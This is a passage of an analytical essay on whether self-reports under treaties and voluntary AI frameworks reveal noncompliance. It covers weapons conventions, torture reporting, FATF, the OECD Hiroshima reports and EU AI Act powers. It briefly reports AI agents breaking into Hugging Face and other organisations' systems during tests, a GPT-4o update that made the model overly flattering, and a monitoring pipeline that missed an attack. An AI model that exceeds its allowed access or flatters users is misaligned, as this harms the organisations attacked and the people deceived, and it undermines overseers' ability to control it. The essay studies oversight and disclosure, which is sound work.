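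This problem especially affects Resolution 1540 because the resolution concerns non-state actors. A government can honestly report that it knows of no illegal weapons work on its territory while a private group is doing such work there. Mountaintop stations can measure CFC-11 because it lasts for decades in the air and spreads around the world, but they cannot detect a private group's weapons work.

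### What Russia admitted about Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme fits the sceptical argument much better. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and production of such weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year as a confidence-building measure. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987, but its reports did not mention that it was running the largest secret biological weapons programme in history.

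In 1991 the members added a form on which states would declare any past offensive or defensive programmes since 1946. Russia used the form in 1992 to declare that the Soviet Union, and briefly Russia itself, had worked on offensive biological weapons from 1946 until March 1992. This was an admission that one of the three governments formally responsible for looking after the treaty had broken it for 17 years.

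Britain and the United States knew about the programme before Russia filled in the form, so the form did not expose it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, had defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and the British and American governments had then confronted Soviet leaders in private. The Soviet Union no longer existed when Russia filled in the form, and President Boris Yeltsin could blame the programme on a state he had helped to dissolve. He therefore had less to gain from hiding it than his predecessors had, and he was also less likely to succeed.

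The declaration also had serious limits. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign visitors, so outsiders could not confirm that work there had ended. The US State Department has repeatedly complained that Russia's later annual reports do not satisfactorily document whether it destroyed the programme or converted it to peaceful use.

The 1992 declaration still has value because a later Russian government that wanted to deny the programme would have to contradict Russia's own written account. Yeltsin's government could also use the form to admit the programme officially, although a speech might have worked almost as well.

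### What inspectors found in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States had threatened air strikes, then negotiated a plan with Russia for Syria to give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, along with 41 facilities at 23 sites. Other countries helped ship the chemicals out, and the last of the declared chemicals left in June 2014.

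Much of Syria's declaration was true, and it led to the destruction of a large arsenal. This is an important exception to sceptics' expectation that self-reports hide whatever is embarrassing. But Syria reported under threat of force, to an organisation with inspectors, and after the attack had made it absurd to deny having chemical weapons.

The declaration was also badly incomplete. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) formed a team to examine it. The team interviewed officials, visited sites, took samples and compared the results with what Syria had declared. Syria amended its declaration many times, for example to add a facility for producing the poison ricin. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues with the declaration, and 19 remained unresolved.

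Some of the omissions had deadly consequences. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN-OPCW investigation concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 other sites might have been involved in chemical weapons activities.

Syria's false declaration became useful evidence because it was a signed, detailed list of sites and quantities. Inspectors who found traces of a nerve agent at a laboratory could compare this with what Syria had declared about that laboratory and demand an explanation. The convention requires a full declaration, so an omission was itself a breach. A vaguer report, such as a statement that Syria opposed chemical weapons and took its duties seriously, would have given inspectors no specific claims to disprove.

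National reports under Resolution 1540 can take that vaguer form, and a government that expected trouble would have good reason to choose it.

### Reporting on torture

Human rights treaties offer more cases than weapons treaties. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) studied reports that 154 parties to the UN Convention against Torture submitted to the Committee against Torture between 1988 and 2014. Each party must report within a year of joining and then at least every four years. The committee's experts review each report.

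Some governments disclose a good deal in these reports. Argentina's 2002 report, for instance, listed investigations into possible misconduct, sorted by province and outcome. Creamer and Simmons found that democracies generally admit their shortcomings, while autocracies often whitewash theirs. New democracies report less often than other countries, but their reports tend to be unusually good.

This pattern supports part of the sceptical argument. A government with a free press may lose little by admitting abuses that newspapers have already covered, while a dictatorship can hide more and has more reason to. The reports are therefore likely to be least informative about some of the governments with the most to hide.

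Creamer and Simmons studied whether taking part in the process led states to treat people better, not whether each report was honest. They measured treatment with a score for how well a state protects people from abuses such as torture, killings and disappearances. A score of zero is the average across countries and years, and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average.

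Comparing states that report with states that do not would be misleading, because rich or democratic states may be both more likely to report and less likely to torture. A country's past record can also affect whether it reports, and reporting can then affect its later record. To account for this, the researchers first estimated how likely each country was to undergo a review in each year, based on its wealth, population, institutions, human rights record and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to countries whose reporting history was unlikely given these factors, which made countries with more reviews more similar to those with fewer. Finally, they compared protection scores two years after each review.

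A single review had an estimated effect of 0.150, which was barely distinguishable from zero and, in some versions of the analysis, indistinguishable from it. The more important result was that each additional review in a country's history was associated with a score about 0.235 higher. By comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was purging the police and military leadership. Fifty-three states had gone through at least three full rounds.

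The result is encouraging, but it is hard to show that the reviews caused the improvement. A government that has decided to stop torture might submit its reports and retrain its police because of that decision. The researchers tried to measure such commitment indirectly, for instance by counting how many human rights treaties a state had joined, but they acknowledge that their method cannot rule out hidden differences. By their calculation, an unexplained advantage of 0.1 for states under review, about two-fifths of the estimated effect, would make the result lose significance at the usual 5 percent level. This makes the result moderately robust, but a government's new commitment to ending torture could, if strong enough, produce a larger advantage than that.

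The study also can't separate the effect of the written report from the effects of what follows it. From 2007 to 2014, the committee typically received more than five shadow reports for each official one, and in most years local groups wrote the majority of them. After Ecuador reported in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence gave an account of ill-treatment in detention that did not match the government's, and the committee repeated the discrepancies in its conclusions. The government's report may have helped mainly by giving the foundation a date, an audience and a text to dispute.

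A review can take years to affect national law. In 2009 the committee told Chile to bring its definition of torture into line with the convention. President Michelle Bachelet proposed a bill that September, but it never left the lower house. Deputies introduced another in 2014, citing the committee's advice, and a law followed in 2016. The committee also wanted to stop torturers from benefiting from amnesties and time limits, but senators removed the article that would have done so. The review helped to change the law, although the law alone does not show whether Chilean police tortured fewer people.

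The 1540 process lacks most of these pressures. Its experts do not question governments in public hearings. Local charities can also interview former prisoners far more easily than they can get into a military laboratory. Even on torture, local groups were reluctant to write shadow reports about governments that used it systematically, so international organisations had to write more of them.

### Management or enforcement

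Self-reports rarely expose deliberate breaches, but how much this matters depends partly on how common such breaches are. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states infrequently break treaties wilfully, and that noncompliance more often occurs because the text is ambiguous, the government lacks the capacity to carry out its promise, or the change takes time. On this view, a self-report is useful because it shows where a government is struggling, so that others can clarify the rule or offer help, and punishing every failure would discourage governments from reporting them.

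Their evidence includes a long list of arms control disputes. The United States accused the Soviet Union of violations every year, but Chayes and Chayes considered nearly all of these accusations open to debate. The exception was a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty limiting missile defences allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory, and this one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. American satellites discovered it in 1983, and here too the government admitted the violation only afterwards, in 1989.

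Chayes and Chayes call their view a background assumption because nobody can measure how often states comply with treaties in general. They also acknowledge that some governments sign human rights treaties to please an audience and have little intention of keeping them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties, but argue that this is because states tend to write treaties that require little change. They compare these states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals and switched to easier music. A visitor who hears few wrong notes might conclude that rehearsals are unnecessary.

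The paper calls the amount of change a treaty requires its "depth". In a simple model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. Each is tempted to cheat, and the temptation grows faster than the benefit of the deal as the cuts get deeper. If one country cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the agreement for some time. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible that deeper agreements generally need stronger penalties.

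A record of honest reporting under an easy treaty is therefore poor evidence of how the same governments would behave under a demanding one. A government that only has to report a law it was going to pass anyway has no reason to lie. It would have much more reason to lie if it had to give up a weapon it considered vital, as the Soviet case shows.

The two positions partly overlap. Chayes and Chayes also want more transparency, partly because a state that expects others to discover a breach has less to gain from committing it. Downs and colleagues do not deny that some failures are innocent. The parties to the Montreal Protocol used both approaches with Libya. They could offer it money to help replace CFCs, and they warned that they might cut off its CFC supply if it missed its targets.

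Resolution 1540 also contains duties of both kinds. Most governments do not want private groups to acquire biological weapons, so a missing criminal law is probably an oversight or a sign of limited capacity. But a government that violates paragraph 1, which bans states from supporting such groups, has almost certainly chosen to, and its national report is very unlikely to contain evidence of the violation.

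## Whether company self-reports reveal noncompliance

Because the Hiroshima Code is voluntary, a company can breach it only by failing to keep a commitment it has made. The OECD describes the reporting framework as a way for organisations to "demonstrate their alignment" with the Code's 11 actions, so a company that files a report is in effect claiming to follow them.

The actions are worded so loosely that only extreme cases are easy to judge. A developer that hid a serious incident from its customers, other companies and every government would, on any reading, have breached Action 4, which covers sharing information. A developer that told only its customers, in a private letter, could argue that it had complied.

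A company can have an incident without being in breach. Under Action 2, companies should deal with incidents after deployment, so even careful companies are expected to have some. If an AI agent breaks into another firm's computers and the developer stops it, finds the cause, and tells the firm and the authorities, the developer has followed Actions 2 and 4. A developer with no plan for handling incidents has done less, even if it has had none.

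A Hiroshima report could reveal a breach if the company admits a gap, gives an answer that other evidence contradicts, or skips a question it should have answered. The 2025 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic contain possible examples of all three, but none proves a breach.

### Admitted gaps

OpenAI made two small admissions in April 2025. It wrote that it discloses the sources of its training data only "at a high level" because of trade secrets. It also listed ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, as "currently under review for future alignment", so OpenAI presumably did not yet follow it. Neither admission shows a breach, because the OECD asks about training data only "as appropriate" and the Code does not require any particular standard. OpenAI also named several other standards that it does follow.

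Anthropic admitted a far more serious problem in 2026, but in its own risk report and not to the OECD. Its blocking classifiers are filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without the filters, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

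Anthropic broke its commitment for eleven months if it had promised to filter all traffic, but it may have kept its commitment if it had promised only to protect its public products. Readers could not have learned about the gap in filtering from Anthropic's 2025 Hiroshima report, because the company filed it the month before it deployed the safeguards.

The admission does show that a company will sometimes publish damaging facts about its own safeguards. Anthropic made it in a risk assessment of its own models, and omitting the gap would have undermined that assessment.

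### Silences

In version 1 of its questionnaire, the OECD used a single question to ask whether and how companies share information about incidents with others and whether they report incidents publicly. Anthropic referred to its Transparency Hub and said it had signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It did not say in the report whether it discloses incidents publicly, and the OECD published the answer anyway.

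Anthropic's OECD filing left out evidence that it had disclosed some incidents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, lists a report on outsiders' misuse of Anthropic's models that the company published in March 2025, the month before it filed. Someone who read only the filing might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had kept such incidents secret.

In November 2025 the institute looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. But OpenAI told the institute in a survey that it has formal response plans, including protocols specific to AI safety incidents, so a company may have a framework it doesn't publish. OpenAI also said it had used its ability to withdraw a model worldwide after an update made GPT-4o overly flattering.

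Failing to disclose AI risks is also too common to be much of a warning sign. Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged no AI risks, and they estimate that the same is true of 62 percent of the largest 1,000. They coded 539 company documents against a list of 24 risks, then emailed companies to invite corrections. Of the 173 companies that received the email, 16 responded, so the researchers may have missed some documents.

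Almost no company in the study acknowledged dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying, although a panel of 272 experts had judged these among the most severe risks. Because nearly all the companies left them out, the omission reveals little about any one company.

### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 allow a better test of disclosure, because it is possible to compare what happened with what the companies reported.

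OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its role before the end of the month and published the report in August.

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations between April and July. According to the news article *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests* (2026), Anthropic discovered this in a review of more than 141,000 test runs and announced it on its own website on 30 July. The announcement came at least three months after the first break-in.

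Another case came out more slowly. In September OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident where AI agents filled a German wiki with content. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such information.

None of these incidents first became public through a Hiroshima report. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on its own website, and in the Hugging Face case the victim was the first to disclose the incident. The OECD recorded the Anthropic break-ins in its public monitor of AI incidents, under the title *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). But it compiles the monitor from news coverage, separately from the Hiroshima reports, and warns that the entries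 do not represent its official views.

### What the companies had told the OECD

When the July incidents happened, the latest public Hiroshima reports from OpenAI and Anthropic dated from 15 April 2025. Both were three months overdue for renewal, though the OECD had just replaced the form. The next reports from both companies appeared on 2 October 2026.

The OECD assigns Anthropic's 2026 report to the second quarter and OpenAI's to the third. If these labels reflect when the companies filed, as they seem to, Anthropic filed by the end of June, before it announced any break-ins, and OpenAI filed between July and September. OpenAI's report may therefore describe the Hugging Face attack, although the questionnaire did not require it to.

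Reports can also be out of date by the time they are published. Anthropic had to attest only that its answers were accurate when it submitted them, and they became public two months after its 30 July announcement. The OECD can request an extra submission between yearly reports. A break-in at another company would have been a good reason to do so, but the OECD's public list shows no extra report from either company.

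OpenAI wrote in its 2025 report that it evaluates advanced AI agents in real time through "unified monitoring pipelines that track and enforce safe behavior". That answer is hard to reconcile with the events of July 2026, when OpenAI did not discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

This example comes closest to a contradiction, but it does not prove that OpenAI's answer was false. OpenAI gave the answer 15 months before the attack and may have meant the agents its customers use, not agents undergoing tests. The monitoring may also have recorded the attack without anyone noticing in time. To settle this, someone would have to ask OpenAI which agents it monitored in April 2025 and which in July 2026.

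OpenAI's answers about incidents are even harder to contradict. It wrote that it shares information "when appropriate" with customers, partners and researchers, and that it publishes posts about incidents "with broader impact". Disclosing the Hugging Face attack within ten days of finding out fits this description. Its weeks of silence about the wiki also fit, if it thought that incident was minor, so the answers cannot be used to show that the company broke its word.

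Anthropic gave critics even less information, because its answers on secure testing and incident records only point to its Transparency Hub.

A deadline would be easier to check, because a regulator can see when a report arrived. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. But as The Next Web points out, these rules cover security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki filled by agents does not clearly fall into either category.

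### Studies of voluntary commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on eight commitments to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

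A score of zero may mean that a company protects its weights badly or that it has published nothing about how it protects them. Companies have good reasons not to publish much about their security. The scores therefore measure how much evidence of good conduct companies publish, and a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in 12 AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers are from SaferAI, a member of the Hiroshima task force. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

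Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that this vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without clear justification, so a company could comply with its framework by lowering the standard.

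These scores measure what the companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it writes. But they are relevant to Hiroshima reports because companies such as OpenAI draw on the same documents in their answers. Some of the vagueness seems avoidable, since a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

### Incidents compared with corporate filings

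The largest comparison of AI incidents with companies' own disclosures, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), uses filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets. It covers 9,001 incidents from three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. About two-thirds of the incidents came from the OECD's own monitor.

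The researchers could compare company filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. They sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, then checked whether the company had warned of the incident's type of risk beforehand. They also checked whether the company warned of it in its next periodic filing or reported the incident itself.

| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
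|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed beforehand** | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| **Not disclosed beforehand** | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

In half the cases, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk before or after the incident. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as security vulnerabilities, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. For instance, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the relevant type of risk before Google's chatbot told a student to die. But Alphabet did not disclose the relevant type of risk before or after changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80 percent.

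Two AI models did most of the sorting, but they agreed closely with human coders on samples. The result depends more on how a match is defined. If a warning about any kind of harm from AI counts as disclosure, the share of incidents that companies missed falls from 50 to 26 percent.

Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, found similarly little disclosure in the United Kingdom. They used an AI model to search 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies and checked every apparent mention of a harm by hand. Only seven reports disclosed a harm that AI had caused. Many of the companies may have had none to disclose, so this number alone does not show that they hid anything.

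By contrast, warnings about AI have become common in British annual reports, and the share that mention it as a risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025. But only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports explained how the risk arises and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets, which was Jaworski and Sutton's standard for a substantive discussion.

### How far the findings apply to Hiroshima reports

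The 50 percent figure from the SEC filings does not apply to reports to the OECD. Companies must tell the SEC about risks that matter to investors, and a harm to Turkish newspapers may never cost Alphabet's shareholders anything. The OECD also asks about risks to people and society, so a Hiroshima report should cover more types of harm.

Companies face less pressure to be honest under the Hiroshima framework than in SEC filings, which are mandatory and can expose a company to legal liability if they are misleading. The OECD's only sanction is to remove a company from its list. Many of the companies that report under the framework are small private firms, which neither of these studies covers.

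The finding that companies seldom report their own incidents is the one most likely to apply to voluntary reporting too. If they report fewer than one in fifty when they can face legal penalties for misleading statements, they are unlikely to report many more in a voluntary questionnaire that has no question about incidents.

The tick boxes in version 2.0 could also become less informative if every company ticks the same ones. Something similar happened with cybersecurity disclosures. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that linked companies' warnings about cyber risks to later breaches. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose these risks whether or not they were especially exposed.

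### Whether the OECD has ever acted

There is no public sign that the OECD has ever delisted an organisation, asked one for supporting documents or had a report corrected. On 30 November 2026 it still listed all 25 reports from the first round, including those from the nine organisations that had not renewed. The rules in the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions* allowed it to delist all nine for lateness.

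The public record could be incomplete. Delisting means removal from the HAIP Brand page, so the OECD could take down a company's logo there and leave its report in the list. The public would not see a request for non-public documents. The list also gives only one publication date per report and has no column for later corrections. But an unpublicized sanction would do little to deter other companies.

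The OECD now also warns readers that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before it publishes them. This is in tension with the completeness check it promises, and makes the OECD unlikely to notice a contradiction on its own. It appears never to have tested the rule against acting inconsistently with a report, even after the events of July 2026.

### The case against punishing candour

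The OECD describes the framework's aims as promoting transparency and fostering peer learning, so supporters can reply that it is not meant to catch noncompliance and that a report can be useful without exposing any. Bogen and colleagues accept that public reporting alone is unlikely to ensure that companies manage risk thoroughly, but they think it can help companies learn from each other and agree on shared terms.

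Penalties could also make the reports less informative, because a company that admitted a failure would fare worse than a vaguer rival. Critics raised the same objection to ranking the reports. California may face a similar problem with SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, so cautious companies have reason to remove any commitment they might fail to meet.

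This is a good argument against punishing companies for what they admit, but it doesn't apply to false statements. The OECD could promise not to hold admissions against a company and still delist one that knowingly gave a false answer. The G7 also wanted more than a forum for learning, since it had asked the OECD for a way to monitor how companies apply the Code.

Companies also learn from each other's failures. A competitor would learn more from reading how Anthropic found three break-ins among 141,000 test runs than from a statement that Anthropic reviews its tests. Publishing failures may improve conduct too. Allmendinger and colleagues cite US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings.

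OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their incidents in 2026 without any promise of leniency from the OECD, so fear of delisting probably isn't what keeps companies from disclosing incidents. The OECD could ask each company to describe one incident from the past year and what it changed in response, though a company could still choose a minor incident and leave out its worst.

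## Outside checks on self-reports

Someone outside a company or government has to check whether its report leaves out the most damaging information. These checks range from confirming that every question on the form was answered to having a laboratory test the AI model directly, and the stronger ones need far more access and money.

### Seven checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What it can detect | Access it needs | Cost |
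|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Blank answers, dead links | The report | Minutes of staff time |
| Follow-up questions | Vague answers with nothing behind them | Someone at the company or ministry who will reply | Hours or days for both sides |
| Comparison with public sources | Contradictions with laws, company documents or news | The internet, sometimes a translator | Days for one report, months for a hundred |
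| Reports by civil society | Conduct that the reporter left out | Witnesses, local knowledge, leaks | Little for the body that receives them, sometimes a great deal for those who write them |
| Peer review | Weak methods, laws that would not work in practice | Officials or engineers who will explain their work to their counterparts | Weeks of expert time, and travel |
| Independent audit | Claims that internal records contradict | Documents, logs, staff | Large fees, staff time, security precautions |
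| Inspection or testing | What is at a site, or what a model can do | Sites, samples, models | Specialists, equipment and usually legal powers |

The OECD checks Hiroshima AI Process reports only for completeness. The 1540 Committee's experts also write to governments with questions and look up their laws. The UN's human rights committees question governments in person and read reports from local groups.

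International bodies should ask follow-up questions more often, because a state or company that has reported vaguely must then give details or visibly refuse. The European Commission describes its "technical compliance dialogues" with AI developers as "a first tool of choice". A state or company can still lie in its answers, but a specific lie gives inspectors something to disprove, as Syria's list of chemical weapons sites did.

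The order in the table is only rough, because a comparison with outside data can sometimes reveal more than an audit. Scientists detected unreported CFC-11 emissions by measuring the air, without needing permission to enter any factories. Such comparisons are much weaker when the reporting party wrote all the public documents, as with the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

### A company's claim about weapons tests

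A developer might write in its Hiroshima report that it tests every model for weapons-related risk before release. That statement would tell readers little if the only test was an employee typing in a few questions the day before the launch, and it would be false if the company tested two models and released a third untested.

A completeness check would catch neither, since the box contains a sentence.

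Follow-up questions would probably expose the empty report. An official could ask which weapons the tests cover, who runs them and what result would stop a release. A company with a real testing programme could answer in an afternoon, while one without would have to decline or invent something. But the company that did not test its third model could answer in detail about the other two, and the official would learn about the third only by asking for a list of all models and test dates.

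A researcher could compare each date on that list with the model's launch and its system card. If the third model's card mentioned no weapons tests, that would be suspicious but not proof, since a company may keep some biological tests secret to avoid helping an attacker.

If a company falsely reports that it tested a model, civil society might discover this by luck, for example if a former employee told a journalist. Outside researchers could question the released model and find that it gives dangerous help. That would show that the safeguards are inadequate, but it wouldn't prove that the report was false, because a company can test a model and still release it with inadequate safeguards.

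Peer reviewers, such as engineers from a government testing institute, would be good at judging a company's tests of its model. They might notice that the company used only multiple-choice questions, or never tested the model with its usual refusals disabled. They would be less likely to notice a model that the company did not report.

An independent auditor with access to internal records should find the missing test. The auditor could get the list of releases from the engineers who put models online and look for a dated test record for each one. This is the first check that would reliably expose the false statement, although a company could still forge the records.

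Testing the model directly would show how dangerous it is now. The company's statement would still be false if the third model turned out to be harmless, and it might be true even if one of the tested models turned out to be dangerous, because the tests could have been poor. An inspector with full access to the models would therefore still need the company's records to check whether the statement was true.

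### A state's claim about its law

Suppose a government reports to the 1540 Committee that its law forbids helping anyone develop a biological weapon. The report would be empty if it named no law and only affirmed the government's commitment to peace, and false if it cited a statute that has nothing to do with weapons.

An empty statement and a false one would both pass a completeness check. A reviewer could expose the empty one by asking for the article and the maximum sentence. Reading the statute would expose the false one, often within a day if the text is online. Gibson and Shirazyan found the errors in South Africa's matrix entry this way. Because laws are public and test records are not, a reviewer would catch the government's false claim at the third check but might not catch the company's until the sixth.

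The remaining checks would show whether the law works. Local lawyers might know that a court had struck down the article. Prosecutors from another country could ask how their counterparts would charge someone who paid for a weapons laboratory but never entered it. An auditor could count investigations and refused export licences, and inspectors could watch customs officers check parcels. Without such checks, a government that wanted to mislead the Committee would do better to pass a good law and not enforce it.

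### How the Financial Action Task Force checks governments

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has perhaps more experience than any other body in checking self-reports from outside. The G7 founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 Recommendations, most of them through nine regional bodies that use the same assessment method.

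An FATF "mutual evaluation" begins with a self-report. Months before the evaluators arrive, the government explains how its laws meet each FATF Recommendation and sends evidence that they work, such as convictions and confiscated assets. The evaluators are mostly officials from other countries, typically lawyers, bank supervisors and financial investigators. They read the laws, ask questions and then spend about two weeks in the country interviewing police, prosecutors, regulators and banks. The government can comment on the draft report. The FATF's members then debate and adopt it, and the FATF publishes it.

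Evaluators rate the country's laws and institutions on each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They separately rate effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on 11 outcomes, one of which is whether the country stops people who spread weapons of mass destruction from raising and moving money. A country with an excellent statute and no investigations can be rated compliant but low on effectiveness. In the 1540 matrix, the same country could get an "X" for enforcement based on the statute alone.

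Bad ratings can lead to public listing. A country on the "grey list" agrees to an action plan, and the FATF sends a team to check the reforms before removing the country from the list. In the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, it asks its members to take countermeasures. Banks and investors also read the lists. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP after a country is put on the grey list. The 1540 Committee and the OECD have no comparably severe penalty.

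The most common criticism is that countries comply only on paper. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), the FATF found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent had only low or moderate effectiveness at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing. Rating laws and effectiveness separately made this gap visible but did not close it.

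Even a good rating for a country's law can soon be out of date. In 2016 evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress later passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and in March 2024 the FATF raised the rating to largely compliant. A year later the US Treasury exempted all domestic companies from the requirement.

Academics have also tested directly whether firms follow the rules, with results that a reader of national laws would not have guessed. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms in more than 180 countries, asking them to set up a company. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich OECD countries.

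Critics also complain that listing falls mainly on poorer countries. The FATF never put the United States on its grey list, despite the country's poor rating on company ownership. It partly conceded the point in 2024, when it agreed to concentrate more on wealthy countries. It has also acknowledged that some governments misuse its standards to restrict charities. Because nobody knows how much dirty money there is, a good effectiveness rating is better evidence that officials are active than that crime has fallen.

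The process is also slow. The last round of evaluations took about a decade, and the FATF wants to finish the current one in six years. A two-week visit every six years may be enough to check a country's banking laws, but an AI developer could replace its models many times between visits.

### Third-party reviews of AI companies

No international body evaluates AI companies as the FATF evaluates countries. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower check, in which an outside firm would review whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

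Homewood and colleagues distinguish this kind of review, which checks compliance, from a review of whether the framework is adequate. A company that promised very little could pass a compliance review easily. A reviewer can grade a vague promise as written, but the grade depends heavily on interpretation. To make the promise easier to check, the company can set graded targets for its processes beforehand or break the promise into yes-or-no checks. For example, if a company promises to keep its safety case (its argument that a model is acceptably safe) accurate after release, the reviewer might check whether two employees are assigned to monitor it and whether the company reviews possible threats every quarter.

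How much a review can find depends on what the company hands over. In the paper's "minimalist" version, the reviewer sees high-level material such as organisation charts, board minutes and public documents, and would probably miss the untested model in the earlier example. In the "comprehensive" version, the reviewer also sees internal reports, messages and system logs, interviews staff and may test the models.

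Finding a qualified reviewer is difficult. The big accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but know little about the most advanced AI, while specialists such as METR know the models but have never carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two. (METR is among the authors' employers, so the paper is not a wholly disinterested guide to who should get the work, though it is frank about METR's lack of experience.)

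The company also has to decide what to disclose. It could:

- keep the review secret;
- announce that it took place, perhaps with the overall result;
- publish a summary;
- publish a detailed report with the changes it plans to make.

A company could also share more with regulators or large customers than with the public. The nuclear industry keeps the results of its peer reviews confidential, although an operator may announce that one has happened. An announcement without the results would add little for readers of a Hiroshima report, because they would again have to take the company's word.

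### Binding questions in the EU

Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, online edition), the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. Unlike an OECD questionnaire, such a request carries the risk of a fine. Under *Article 101*, a provider that ignores a request, or negligently or intentionally gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

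The Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests but did not name the companies.

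The requests seem to be binding, though their title has caused some confusion. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information", and according to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a "simple" request under another part of the AI Act. That rule concerns AI systems, however, whereas Article 91 covers general-purpose models and obliges the provider to answer.

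Officials can test the model themselves under the European Commission's *Article 92* if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows them to request access to a model's weights and source code, and all the access that the company's employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging of their activity, so that it can't see which tests they run.

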